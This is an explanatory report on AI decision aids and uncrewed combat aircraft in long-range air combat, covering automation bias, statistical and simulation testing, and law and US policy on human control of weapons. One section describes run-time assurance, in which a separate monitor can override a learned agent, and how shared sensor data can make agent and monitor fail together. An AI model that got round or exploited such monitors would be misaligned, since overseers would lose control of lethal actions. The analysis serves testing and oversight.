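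When programs are linked in a chain, their errors compound. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A person who checks only the final plan may have trouble finding which step went wrong.

A later round changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, which is a useful test of whether software can keep up with rule changes. Henley quotes the lead scientist in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Henley gives no figures for accuracy or for how quickly the software adapted.

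### From a plan to a single shot

These results apply only partly to a missile shot, because a battle manager can fix a plan that is mostly right, but a pilot cannot launch a missile on a mostly right recommendation and correct the decision afterwards. One DASH 3 participant described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Planning problems also usually have many acceptable answers, and the experiments judged whether an answer would work. The question of whether a distant aircraft is an airliner has only one right answer, and the data may not contain it. In DASH 2 the targets were already identified, and in DASH 3 people and software worked from the same prepared figures, including each weapon's probability of success. The software therefore did well on planning, which comes after identification, the step that led to the worst accidents.

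People's weakness under pressure does carry over to air combat. Stressed participants forgot things they had read that day, and a fighter pilot has even less time. Software would also plausibly be better than a pilot at choosing which missile to use and when, since those choices are calculations with many inputs.

Fighter pilots normally get directions from controllers who watch the radar. In August 2025, US pilots took directions from an AI system for the first time, according to Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025). If software replaces the controller, the pilot gets faster directions but loses a second person who might notice a mistake.

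### Explanations, confidence scores and forced checks

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but they take time to read. At four words a second, a 30-word explanation takes 7.5 seconds, or half the time available for each recommendation in the example. Explanations can also persuade people to accept a wrong recommendation. The battle managers in DASH 2 said the software's reasons gave them more confidence, which helps only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

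A short note on the evidence would probably work better than an argument for the recommendation. For example, a warning beside "no friendly reply" that IFF is unreliable takes about two seconds to read.

Displaying uncertainty is faster, since a pilot can read a number at a glance. But the confidence scores in the CCA experiment were wrong in some missions, and participants were less accurate in those missions. A score of 85 per cent helps only if about 85 of every 100 tracks with that score are targets, and jamming or a new type of decoy can change that proportion without changing the displayed score. Letting people open the sensor data is a sensible safeguard, although Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants did so.

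A forced check makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the software's. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) used this procedure in a mission-planning task. The West Point experiment's design also includes it, which may be one reason the cadets accepted so little wrong advice. But the check takes time. If the unaided judgement takes 7 to 10 seconds, a pilot with 15 seconds has 5 to 8 left to compare the answers, and a pilot with 7.5 seconds has at most half a second. It would make sense to require the check for identification but not for launch timing, where a person's unaided guess adds little.

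Giving each operator fewer aircraft leaves more time per recommendation, but it costs more because the force needs more pilots. Limiting how many weapon recommendations can be open at once is cheaper. A pilot could direct six CCAs while the software presented no more than two shots at a time, which would leave 30 seconds for each in the example. Some opportunities would pass while they waited in the queue, so it would matter a great deal which ones the software presented first.

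The most promising remedy is to make decisions earlier, when the pilot has time to spare. If a radar aircraft has already identified the targets, the fighter pilot gains 40 seconds. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) makes a related case for civil aviation. When software suddenly recommends an airport for an emergency landing, pilots have to work backwards from the recommendation to check whether it fits. Continuous support instead helps them keep track of nearby airports and their conditions throughout the flight, before they need one. The researchers compared the two approaches with 32 professional pilots.

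For a missile shot, continuous support might mean displaying the evidence for each track's identity from first contact, so that the pilot has already formed a view when the software recommends firing. However, an early decision can go out of date, as an order to a CCA can. The final check should therefore cover only what has changed since the pilot identified the target and approved the attack. Software can list the changes, such as a turn for home or two tracks that merged, and a pilot can review one or two items in a few seconds.

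### More authority for software, or a better check?

The case for giving software more authority is strongest when people are poor at checking its recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 shots, 900 of them proper and 100 mistaken. The table applies the French error rates to those recommendations, assuming people are equally likely to misjudge a good one and a bad one.

| Person checking | Proper shots approved | Mistaken shots approved | Mistakes among all shots fired |
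|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Wrong half the time (before training) | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Wrong a quarter of the time (after training) | 675 | 25 | 3.6% |

A person who is wrong half the time blocks half of the proper shots without making the remaining ones any more reliable. In a war, each blocked shot may leave an enemy aircraft free to fire back. Requiring human approval under those conditions therefore sacrifices proper shots for very little protection. The DASH 3 results strengthen this argument, because software that plans better than stressed people could well time shots better too.

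The trained checker stops three quarters of the mistakes but also rejects a quarter of the proper shots. That is probably a bad trade if the mistakes only waste missiles, but few commanders would hesitate to accept it if the mistakes are shots at airliners. The calculation also assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the software's. A pilot who sees only what the software shows may reject good shots at the same rate but miss the mistakes that matter most.

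The opposing argument concerns the first row, where the person has the authority to refuse but never does, so approval has become a formality that adds delay and someone to blame. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the danger comes mainly from people over-relying on machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from cases that include the Patriot shoot-downs, and recommends changes to training, design and procedures.

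The Air Force's use of the term "on the loop" suggests how this could happen gradually. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person "on the loop" as one who will "just make some final decisions" after the computer has done all the recommending, prioritizing and sequencing. Because that person still approves each action, a commander could truthfully say that a human decides, even if the human sees only one option and has seven seconds to accept it.

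Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. Once a pilot has identified the target and ordered the attack, asking the pilot to approve the exact second of launch adds little. Human judgment is much more useful in identifying the target, where the software may lack the decisive fact and someone else may have it. The West Point results suggest that trained people can resist bad advice about identification when they have a few seconds, usable evidence and an opinion of their own.

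Software could also have more authority to hold fire than to fire. A program that cancels a shot because two tracks have merged does not need to wait for a person's approval, and neither does the Aegis check for friendly replies. False cancellations would prevent some good shots, and in a close fight one of them could lead to the loss of the aircraft. But a pilot can often take a cancelled shot a few seconds later, and may have no way to recall a missile after firing it.

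## How can such systems be tested before anyone relies on them?

Whether software should have more authority over a shot depends partly on how often it is wrong, but testers have very few real long-range shots to measure this. Dantas and colleagues note that real flight data for training combat agents are scarce, expensive to gather and often classified. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulators, which often share assumptions with the software being tested.

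### Too few shots, targets and ranges

A live shot uses up a missile and often a target drone, needs a large area of empty airspace, and gives one result. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that modern weapons need more airspace than the US test ranges have. The office also wants more full-size targets to shoot at and more aircraft that can stand in for an advanced enemy's fighters, with similar radars and jammers. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible".

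Simulation is also limited by a shortage of validated threat models. DOT&E warns that rival powers develop weapons faster than analysts can build and validate detailed models of them. Some recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare equipment had only two threat models validated by US intelligence agencies.

### What a simulator can leave out

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the "reality gap". In missile engagements, the first source of this gap is the target's behavior. PoKER assumes that a target takes at least 15 seconds to react. Testing in a simulator with the same assumption would never reveal that real pilots react sooner, however many shots the test included.

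A simulator also needs realistic sensor errors. A simple one adds a small random error to each radar measurement, and these errors average out within seconds. A real radar may show two aircraft as one for half a minute, which averaging will not fix. Simple simulators can also miss equipment faults. On the Gettysburg, old IFF data stayed on the screen, which would not have happened in a simulator where IFF either works or doesn't.

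Opponents also use decoys and jamming to produce false readings that look right. Testers can respond with adversarial testing, in which people or another program search for inputs that make the software fail. But the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that this testing relies on assumptions about the adversary that may be wrong.

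Finally, real opponents adapt, unlike those the Brazilian agents trained against. Even after a good test against current tactics, a system may fail more often than it did in the test once an enemy has watched it in use.

A second simulator, built by different people, would expose some shared assumptions. The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulations to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

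### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. For large n, the limit is about 3/n.

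| Trials, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

The two published CCA firings belong in the first row, even if they count as trials of the same system. Two firings alone can't rule out that a CCA would fail to launch a missile three times out of four. Nobody believes the failure rate is that high, because of ground tests and experience with the AIM-120.

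If one of 3,000 trials fails, the upper limit on the estimated failure rate rises to about 1 in 630. Testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

The trials also have to be independent, and flight tests rarely are. DefenseScoop reports that in 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A on 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. If all 27 succeeded and were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5%. But intercepts on one flight share the same weather, equipment and probably the same target. If they were so alike that each flight counted as one trial, the failure rate could be as high as 31%.

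A trial can measure how often a failure happens only if that failure could occur during the trial. Three thousand error-free shots at drones over a closed range would not show how often the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, because no airliners would be there. An air force could easily test for that mistake by running the software on live radar data from ordinary air traffic, with no weapon connected, and counting how often it recommended a shot. It could collect 3,000 airliner tracks quite quickly, but most would be easy cases with a working transponder and a normal route, so testers would have to seek out harder ones.

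### Why simulated trials do not fill the gap

A computer can run a million simulated engagements. If the software fails in none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, but only in simulation. Suppose the simulator leaves out a data-link fault that affects one real engagement in 200, and the software fails in half of those cases. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 400, more than 800 times the calculated limit. Ten million more runs without a failure would lower that limit without changing the real failure rate.

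Testers can check a simulator against live shots, but a small number of shots is only a weak check. If the simulator predicts that 80 per cent of shots in certain conditions will hit, and eight out of ten live shots do, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere between 44 and 97 per cent.

During live shots, instruments can record the missile's speed and position throughout its flight, and engineers can compare thousands of these measurements with the simulation. Ten shots may therefore be enough to find a serious error in the modelled drag or motor. They provide much less evidence about how enemy pilots react, because the target is usually a drone following a plan.

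The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other conditions. Twelve factors with six possible values each already give more than two billion combinations.

DOT&E recommends statistical design of experiments, which means choosing trials so that each gives as much information as possible. A common approach is to test every pair of values from different factors together at least once. With twelve factors of six values each, there are about two billion possible combinations, but covering every pair takes at least 36 trials and in practice somewhat more. This works well for finding faults that two conditions cause together, but it can miss those that need three or four. The Gettysburg shoot-down involved a faulty IFF, a data link that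 had been down, reduced radar coverage and a new shift of operators, all on the same evening.

### The case for testing in simulation first

A strong argument for simulation is that it finds faults sooner than test flights do. Suppose a fault appears in one fight out of 1,000. Developers would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 simulated fights, but only about a 5 per cent chance in 50 test flights. The simulated fights might take one night, and nobody is at risk if the software does something dangerous.

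A simulator can expose faults even if it doesn't estimate the failure rate accurately. If an agent fires at a friendly aircraft in simulation, either the agent or the simulator has a fault that engineers need to fix. DOT&E points out that shortfalls are much cheaper and easier to correct early in development.

Some tests are possible only in simulation. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility for testing the F-35 fighter, ran scenarios with too many threats to recreate in the open air. The office considered the facility essential to an adequate test of the aircraft.

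Simulation is much better at revealing faults than at proving that none are left. The guidebook similarly recommends using simulation alongside live tests, not instead of them. It also notes that some decision software may run realistically only in real time. At that speed, a million ten-minute fights would take 19 years on one machine, or a week on a thousand.

### Do shots rated at 70 per cent succeed 70 per cent of the time?

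Kill probabilities are calibrated if they match how often shots succeed, so that shots rated at 70 per cent, for example, succeed about 70 per cent of the time. To check this, testers sort the shots into bands by their rating and count the hits in each band.

Operators need calibration more than a low average error, because they compare the displayed probability with a threshold. Suppose an aid is exactly right on 85 per cent of launches but rates the rest at about 70 per cent when only 55 per cent of them succeed. Its mean error is 2.25 points, slightly better than PoKER's, but a pilot whose rule is to fire above 60 per cent would wrongly take every one of the overrated shots. If testers had published results for each band of predicted probability, the squadron could at least have raised its threshold or had the display corrected.

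Testing calibration alone is not enough. In the simulated battles that Dantas and colleagues used to study launch timing, about 12 per cent of shots killed their target. An aid that gave every shot a 12 per cent chance of a kill would have been well calibrated there but would not have helped anyone choose between shots.

The main published measures for these aids do not show whether their predicted probabilities are well calibrated. For PoKER, Dantas and colleagues report three average error measures and R². They had already sorted the data into 34 bands of kill probability to give the training and test sets the same mix, so comparing predictions with results in each band would have taken little extra work. That comparison would still have measured calibration only against the simulator, and they say the method needs further empirical validation. For the launch-timing models, the main scores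 are precision, recall and F1, which measure the quality of the yes-or-no advice rather than the probability behind it.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that, in AI testing generally, technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. It recommends that programme offices keep revising their metrics with testers and operators.

Testers need many shots to check whether the software's predicted success rates are accurate. With 100 shots rated at 70 per cent, they can estimate the true success rate to within about 9 percentage points either way. To get within 5 points, they need about 320 shots. Checking ten bands of predicted success rates takes roughly ten times as many, which is far more than any air force will fire for a test.

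Exercises are a more realistic source of data. The 1,489 shots that de Lima Filho and colleagues took from five years of exercises would average almost 150 for each of ten bands. Because the missiles were simulated, these shots cannot be used to check the missile model, but they record how real pilots reacted, and pilot reactions are the part of the estimate with the weakest support.

### Predicting who will win a simulated fight

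Testers who run thousands of simulated fights can't watch them all, so they need a way to find the ones worth watching. Li and Castor (2026) tested models that might help. Their report, *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, and uses data from simulated intercepts in which autonomous agents flew two aircraft against two for DARPA's AIR programme.

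Researchers trained four models to predict the winner of an air fight from 53 features, including the distance between aircraft, height, speed and missiles available. The models were a simple feed-forward neural network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a neural network that processes a sequence of measurements in order, a random forest and XGBoost. The LSTM was best early in a fight and predicted the winner correctly 87.8 per cent of the time after one minute. XGBoost was the most accurate overall, at 91.7 per cent, and reached 84.7 per cent after seven minutes.

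These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often each side won. If one side won 85 per cent of the fights, always naming that side would do almost as well as the LSTM. XGBoost's R² of 0.712 suggests it did much better than such guessing, but the abstract gives no similar figure for the one-minute result.

If the LSTM's result holds up, the winner of a fight can be nearly certain after one minute. The outcome of such a fight probably depends mostly on the starting positions or on a difference between the two sides, so it would provide little evidence about the agents' later decisions, including many of their shots. Testers could use the model to choose starting positions from which either side might win.

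The model's wrong predictions may be even more useful. In 10,000 fights, a model with 91.7 per cent accuracy would predict the wrong winner in about 830. In some of those, an agent probably squandered a winning position, and in others it may have found a plan that was rare in the model's training data. An experienced pilot would have to watch the fights to tell the difference, but would have about 830 to review instead of 10,000.

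Li and Castor also examined whether the models could predict tactical errors and novel game plans, but the accuracy figures in their abstract are for predicting the winner. They propose adding rules of engagement and acceptable risk in more complex scenarios. Until someone adds them, testers could count a win as a success even if the agent won by breaking the rules of engagement.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

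Flight testing usually proceeds in stages, each replacing something simulated with something real. Engineers first run the software against simulated aircraft. They then connect it to the real aircraft's computer, which shows whether it can produce decisions in time, and let pilots fly with or against it in a simulator. After that, it can fly on a surrogate aircraft, such as the X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard.

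In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force's test pilot school worked with the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. They trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions and then flew them on the X-62A, Aerospace America reports. An agent that has coped with many slightly wrong versions of an aircraft should be more likely to cope with the real one. Varying the conditions helps with errors in quantities the designers thought to vary, such as weight or drag, but not with factors they left out of the simulation.

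Testers can also fly real aircraft with simulated missiles, as Saab and Helsing did with Centaur. This makes hundreds of shots affordable. DOT&E wants better weapon models for this kind of testing, and better models of electronic warfare.

In the last stage of testing, ordinary units use the system in an exercise. In July 2026, MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* described a CCA exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that lasted several days and went beyond the usual flight-test setting. Exercises like this can reveal problems that specialist test crews avoid without noticing, such as an operator misunderstanding an order on the screen.

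### Safety limits outside the learned policy

Engineers can't check a trained network by reading it line by line, so they often put a separate, simpler program around it, an approach called run-time assurance. The outer program monitors the aircraft and can override the agent, for example by turning the aircraft away from a boundary. The behaviour tree in the Brazilian agents does something similar when its collision-avoidance rules take over from the learned policy.

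An independent outer program that blocks forbidden shots can greatly reduce the amount of testing. To show directly that a system takes a forbidden shot in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. If the agent attempts such a shot in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements and the outer program misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, the combined rate is also below 1 in 10,000. Testers can support each of those two figures with about 300 clean trials. For the outer program, they would feed in forbidden shots and check that it blocked them.

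Using an outer program to check the agent's decisions to fire works only if the two programs fail independently. If the radar merges a friendly aircraft and an enemy one into a single track, the agent may choose to fire at it, and the outer program may find nothing wrong because it relies on the same radar data. The outer program therefore needs its own data as well as its own code.

The outer program can enforce only limits that someone can define and measure, such as boundaries, minimum heights and a ban on firing at a track with a friendly reply. A rule against firing at civilians is unsuitable because the software has to infer who is civilian. The guidebook calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. It also says that the outer program itself needs verification and uses some of the computer's capacity.

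Testers should count overrides as well as accidents. An agent that completes 300 flights safely but needs an override on 40 of them is much less trustworthy than its accident record suggests.

### Testing again after every update

A test result applies only to the version tested. Helsing produced a new version of Centaur every week, and a retrained network can behave differently even in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. Strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure has to restart with each version.

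Testers can avoid some of the work by running recorded engagements through the old and new versions and listing every case in which the decision to fire has changed. People then review 50 changed decisions instead of 3,000 engagements. The guidebook also recommends isolating critical code, so that a change to a display, for example, does not require new tests of the weapon release. Neither method works as well for a system that keeps learning after delivery, because a test measures its performance only at the time of the test.

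The US military already struggles to retest conventional software. DOT&E reports that the F-35 programme will not have enough test aircraft to fly in realistic formations. It also calls the plan for delivering updated F-35 simulators "unacceptable", because only one is under contract after next year's software release. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Defense Department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates.

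Some faults will appear only after delivery. The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need further testing in service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring and teams that try to make the system fail. This is sensible, but squadrons will be using the weapon while testers are still finding out how often it fails.

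### Who checks the testers' work?

The guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically, which would include a CCA. It excludes decision aids for people, such as software that only advises a pilot when to shoot, although a pilot with a few seconds to decide may depend on that software almost as heavily as on an autonomous system. The title of the Department of Defense's separate manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), refers to "artificial intelligence-enabled" as well as autonomous systems, so the manual may cover some of these aids.

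DOT&E, the office responsible for independent oversight, has shrunk since the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its civilian staff in May 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes figures that show the effect.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorized civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
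| Posts for air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell too, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result. For example, missile software might greatly overestimate the chance of a hit for a certain range of shots, and nobody would have had the time or knowledge to look for the error.

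In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), GAO recommended changes to testing policy, including a requirement that testers contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO reported that it was still planning the revision as of March 2026. Early involvement is particularly useful with learned agents, because testers need the software to record its sensor data, its estimates and the options it rejected. Requiring those records in the first contract is much easier than adding them after an unexplained shot.

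## What do law and military policy require of the human?

Neither the law of armed conflict nor US military policy requires a person to approve every missile launch, but both put duties on people. For a long-range shot, the hardest duty is identifying the target. An operator with fifteen seconds can rarely do that alone, so much of the duty falls on the commanders who decide beforehand which aids to use and where, and what checks to require.

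### The rules for attacking an aircraft

The fullest written version of the rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, China and most US allies are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighter aircraft. An airliner is a civilian object and loses its protection only if it is used for military purposes, such as carrying troops to the front.

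People who plan or decide on an attack must also do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Britain and several other countries have declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A pilot facing an incoming missile therefore has to check less than one on a quiet patrol with a radar aircraft available to help.

The protocol is less clear about air-to-air combat than about bombing. Its detailed precautions mainly cover attacks that may harm people on land. For operations in the air, a separate paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. According to the Red Cross's commentary, this is slightly less demanding than requiring all feasible precautions. Many lawyers think the customary duty to verify also applies in the air. The difference probably matters little in practice, since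 it is hard to imagine a check before firing at a possible airliner that would be feasible but unreasonable to expect.

A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, published by a group of experts through a Harvard research programme, is more specific, though not binding. It lists evidence that can help verify what an aircraft in flight is: sight, answers to radio warnings, infrared, radar and electronic signatures, identification codes, formation, height, speed, course and air traffic control information. It calls for using the best means available, given how immediate the threat is. Most BVR pilots have only some of this evidence, and the operator of an uncrewed aircraft may see even that only as a label.

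Under the manual, an airliner is presumed not to be contributing to military action if doubt remains. The US Defense Department adopted a similar rule in July 2023, when it revised its law-of-war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The standing order on the Vincennes set nearly the opposite presumption by labelling every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

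Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Suppose an airliner is flying a few kilometres behind an enemy bomber. A shot with a kill probability of 0.2 offers a quarter of the expected advantage of one at 0.8, and it may put the airliner in more danger, because a missile that misses the bomber could hit the airliner. A low-probability shot could therefore be unlawful on an airline route, even if it would only waste a missile over empty ocean.

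Finally, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This duty applies only while the attacker can still stop the attack, and the protocol doesn't require every missile to have a recall function. But attackers must also take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. An air force would have trouble arguing that it had taken such precautions if it could easily have let operators cancel an order to a CCA before launch but chose not to.

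### What a commander has to know about an aid

The Defense Department's law-of-war manual places these duties on persons and explicitly not on weapons. A commander may rely on software, as on a radar operator's report, if doing so is reasonable given what the commander knows about the software.

| Duty | What people need to know to meet it |
|---|---|
| Verify the target | Which evidence of identity the aid used, and whether those sensors were working |
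| Weigh the harm to civilians | What else is flying near the missile's path, and how well the seeker tells aircraft apart |
| Choose the safer of two workable methods | Whether waiting, moving or asking another aircraft would give better evidence |
| Cancel when the facts change | How long an order stays valid, and the last moment at which cancelling it works |

A commander can meet these requirements without understanding neural networks. It is more useful to know what the aid leaves out, such as the target's identity in PoKER's case, and how often it is wrong in similar conditions.

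Before fielding new weapons, means or methods of warfare, parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether using them would be lawful. The United States does the same as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether a separate decision aid counts as a means of warfare. If it doesn't, software that strongly influences who gets shot at could reach a cockpit without such a review, even though the missile itself was reviewed years ago.

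### Directive 3000.09

The US policy on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update, which is now overdue because the deadline passed on 3 September. CSIS notes that the department must now also review the directive every year. No new version seems to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. An unpublished replacement could exist, but a 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

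The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say this means involving people in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so a commander could satisfy the standard by approving each shot in one situation and by setting an area and a time limit in another.

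Under the 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The 2023 definition is nearly the same. A semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator to select its targets, but not to approve the launch.

The Pentagon therefore doesn't require a "human in the loop" for every shot, and the phrase doesn't appear in the directive. It is easy to think otherwise because, according to Just Security, people routinely use the terms for different kinds of autonomy interchangeably. The directive also doesn't ban any category of weapon, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version does not prohibit the development of any particular system.

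Missiles that find their target with their own radar after launch, such as the AIM-120 on a long shot, normally count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view as far as possible. If a crew launched one towards an area without choosing a target, so that it would home on whatever it found, that shot would be hard to call semi-autonomous.

Under these definitions, a CCA that loses its radio link can finish attacking a target that its operator selected and remain semi-autonomous. If it then picked a new target by itself, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version made this an explicit design rule for armed uncrewed aircraft.

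Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary responsible for research at the first stage and the one responsible for procurement at the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption covers much of what Aegis and Patriot do. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

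Testing duties apply to both kinds of weapon. Testers must show that a system works in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The system must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. If the system changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. The directive aims to prevent failures including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications and software faults. All four contributed to the shoot-down by the Gettysburg, a ship whose weapons have had human operators for decades.

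The time-and-area requirement could resolve some of the questions about stale orders. If an operator intends an attack to end within two minutes, a CCA that fires after three violates the requirement. But someone has to record that intention in a form the software can apply, and the directive doesn't set a default.

### A stricter promise for the CCA

The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from a CCA, which is stricter than the directive. The directive would allow an autonomous CCA after the two reviews, or a semi-autonomous one whose software picks the moment to fire. Taken at face value, the promise rules out the autonomous CCA and may also rule out the semi-autonomous one.

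The promise is also much easier to withdraw, because it appears in a press release. In the same release, the U.S. Air Force calls CCAs "semi-autonomous systems". It could later let software time the shots, and the CCAs would still fit that label and need no senior review. Whether this broke the promise would depend on what the Air Force meant by "decision to release".

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July. A separate Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense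 Act of 2026*, would put planning and oversight of autonomous weapons into law. Its stated policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, subject to safeguards.

A statute would be harder to change than a directive, but it wouldn't necessarily be stricter. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

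### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia have both argued at the United Nations that existing law is enough. They say it already governs every weapon, and that what matters is whether people use a weapon lawfully, however much of the work software does. US diplomats have added that automation can protect civilians, for example through more accurate guidance. The two countries are right that existing law governs missiles, since the duties to verify and to cancel apply to a CCA just as they do to a crewed fighter. But the law uses words such as "feasible" and "appropriate", so each government decides for itself whether seven seconds of checking is enough.

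The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects people can't adequately predict or explain, and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. It also proposes requiring human supervision that allows timely intervention. It is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

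A CCA that attacked any track meeting preset conditions would fit the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's proposals might allow a pilot to use that mode for a few minutes in a closed area over the ocean, but probably not for a twenty-minute patrol across an airline route. The proposals would mostly not apply to a CCA attacking one assigned target.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that bans systems that target people and systems that people can't meaningfully control. Campaigners object to letting a machine decide to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person, because a machine can't understand what a death means or be held responsible for one. The ban on targeting people is aimed at weapons that detect and attack people. It might not cover a missile that homes on a crewed fighter, so the argument about BVR combat would mostly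 be about meaningful control.

Military leaders worry that waiting for human approval takes too long. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, told the New York Times in 2023 that whether people make individual decisions could be the difference between winning and losing. If one side waits ten seconds for approval and the other doesn't, the side that waits may lose aircraft and pilots. This is a serious argument about when to fire, but a weaker one about identifying the target, because launching faster doesn't improve identification.

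Ramos (2026), a former member of a US Army Ranger platoon that fought in Afghanistan in 2009, argues for human judgement over machines in *We Shot the Wrong People*, despite the mistake the title describes.

Any binding limit would also be hard to check. Two uncrewed fighters could look identical even if only one was programmed to wait for human approval, and a software update could change that programming overnight. Inspectors could count the aircraft, as they do missiles, but would learn little about whether they complied. Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that much of the law of armed conflict has the same problem, since nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions either, and militaries still train their people to follow it.

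### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. A review conference on 16–20 November 2026 was due to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement, according to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), written before it met. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

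Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed. The talks ran into Saturday, 21 November, and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

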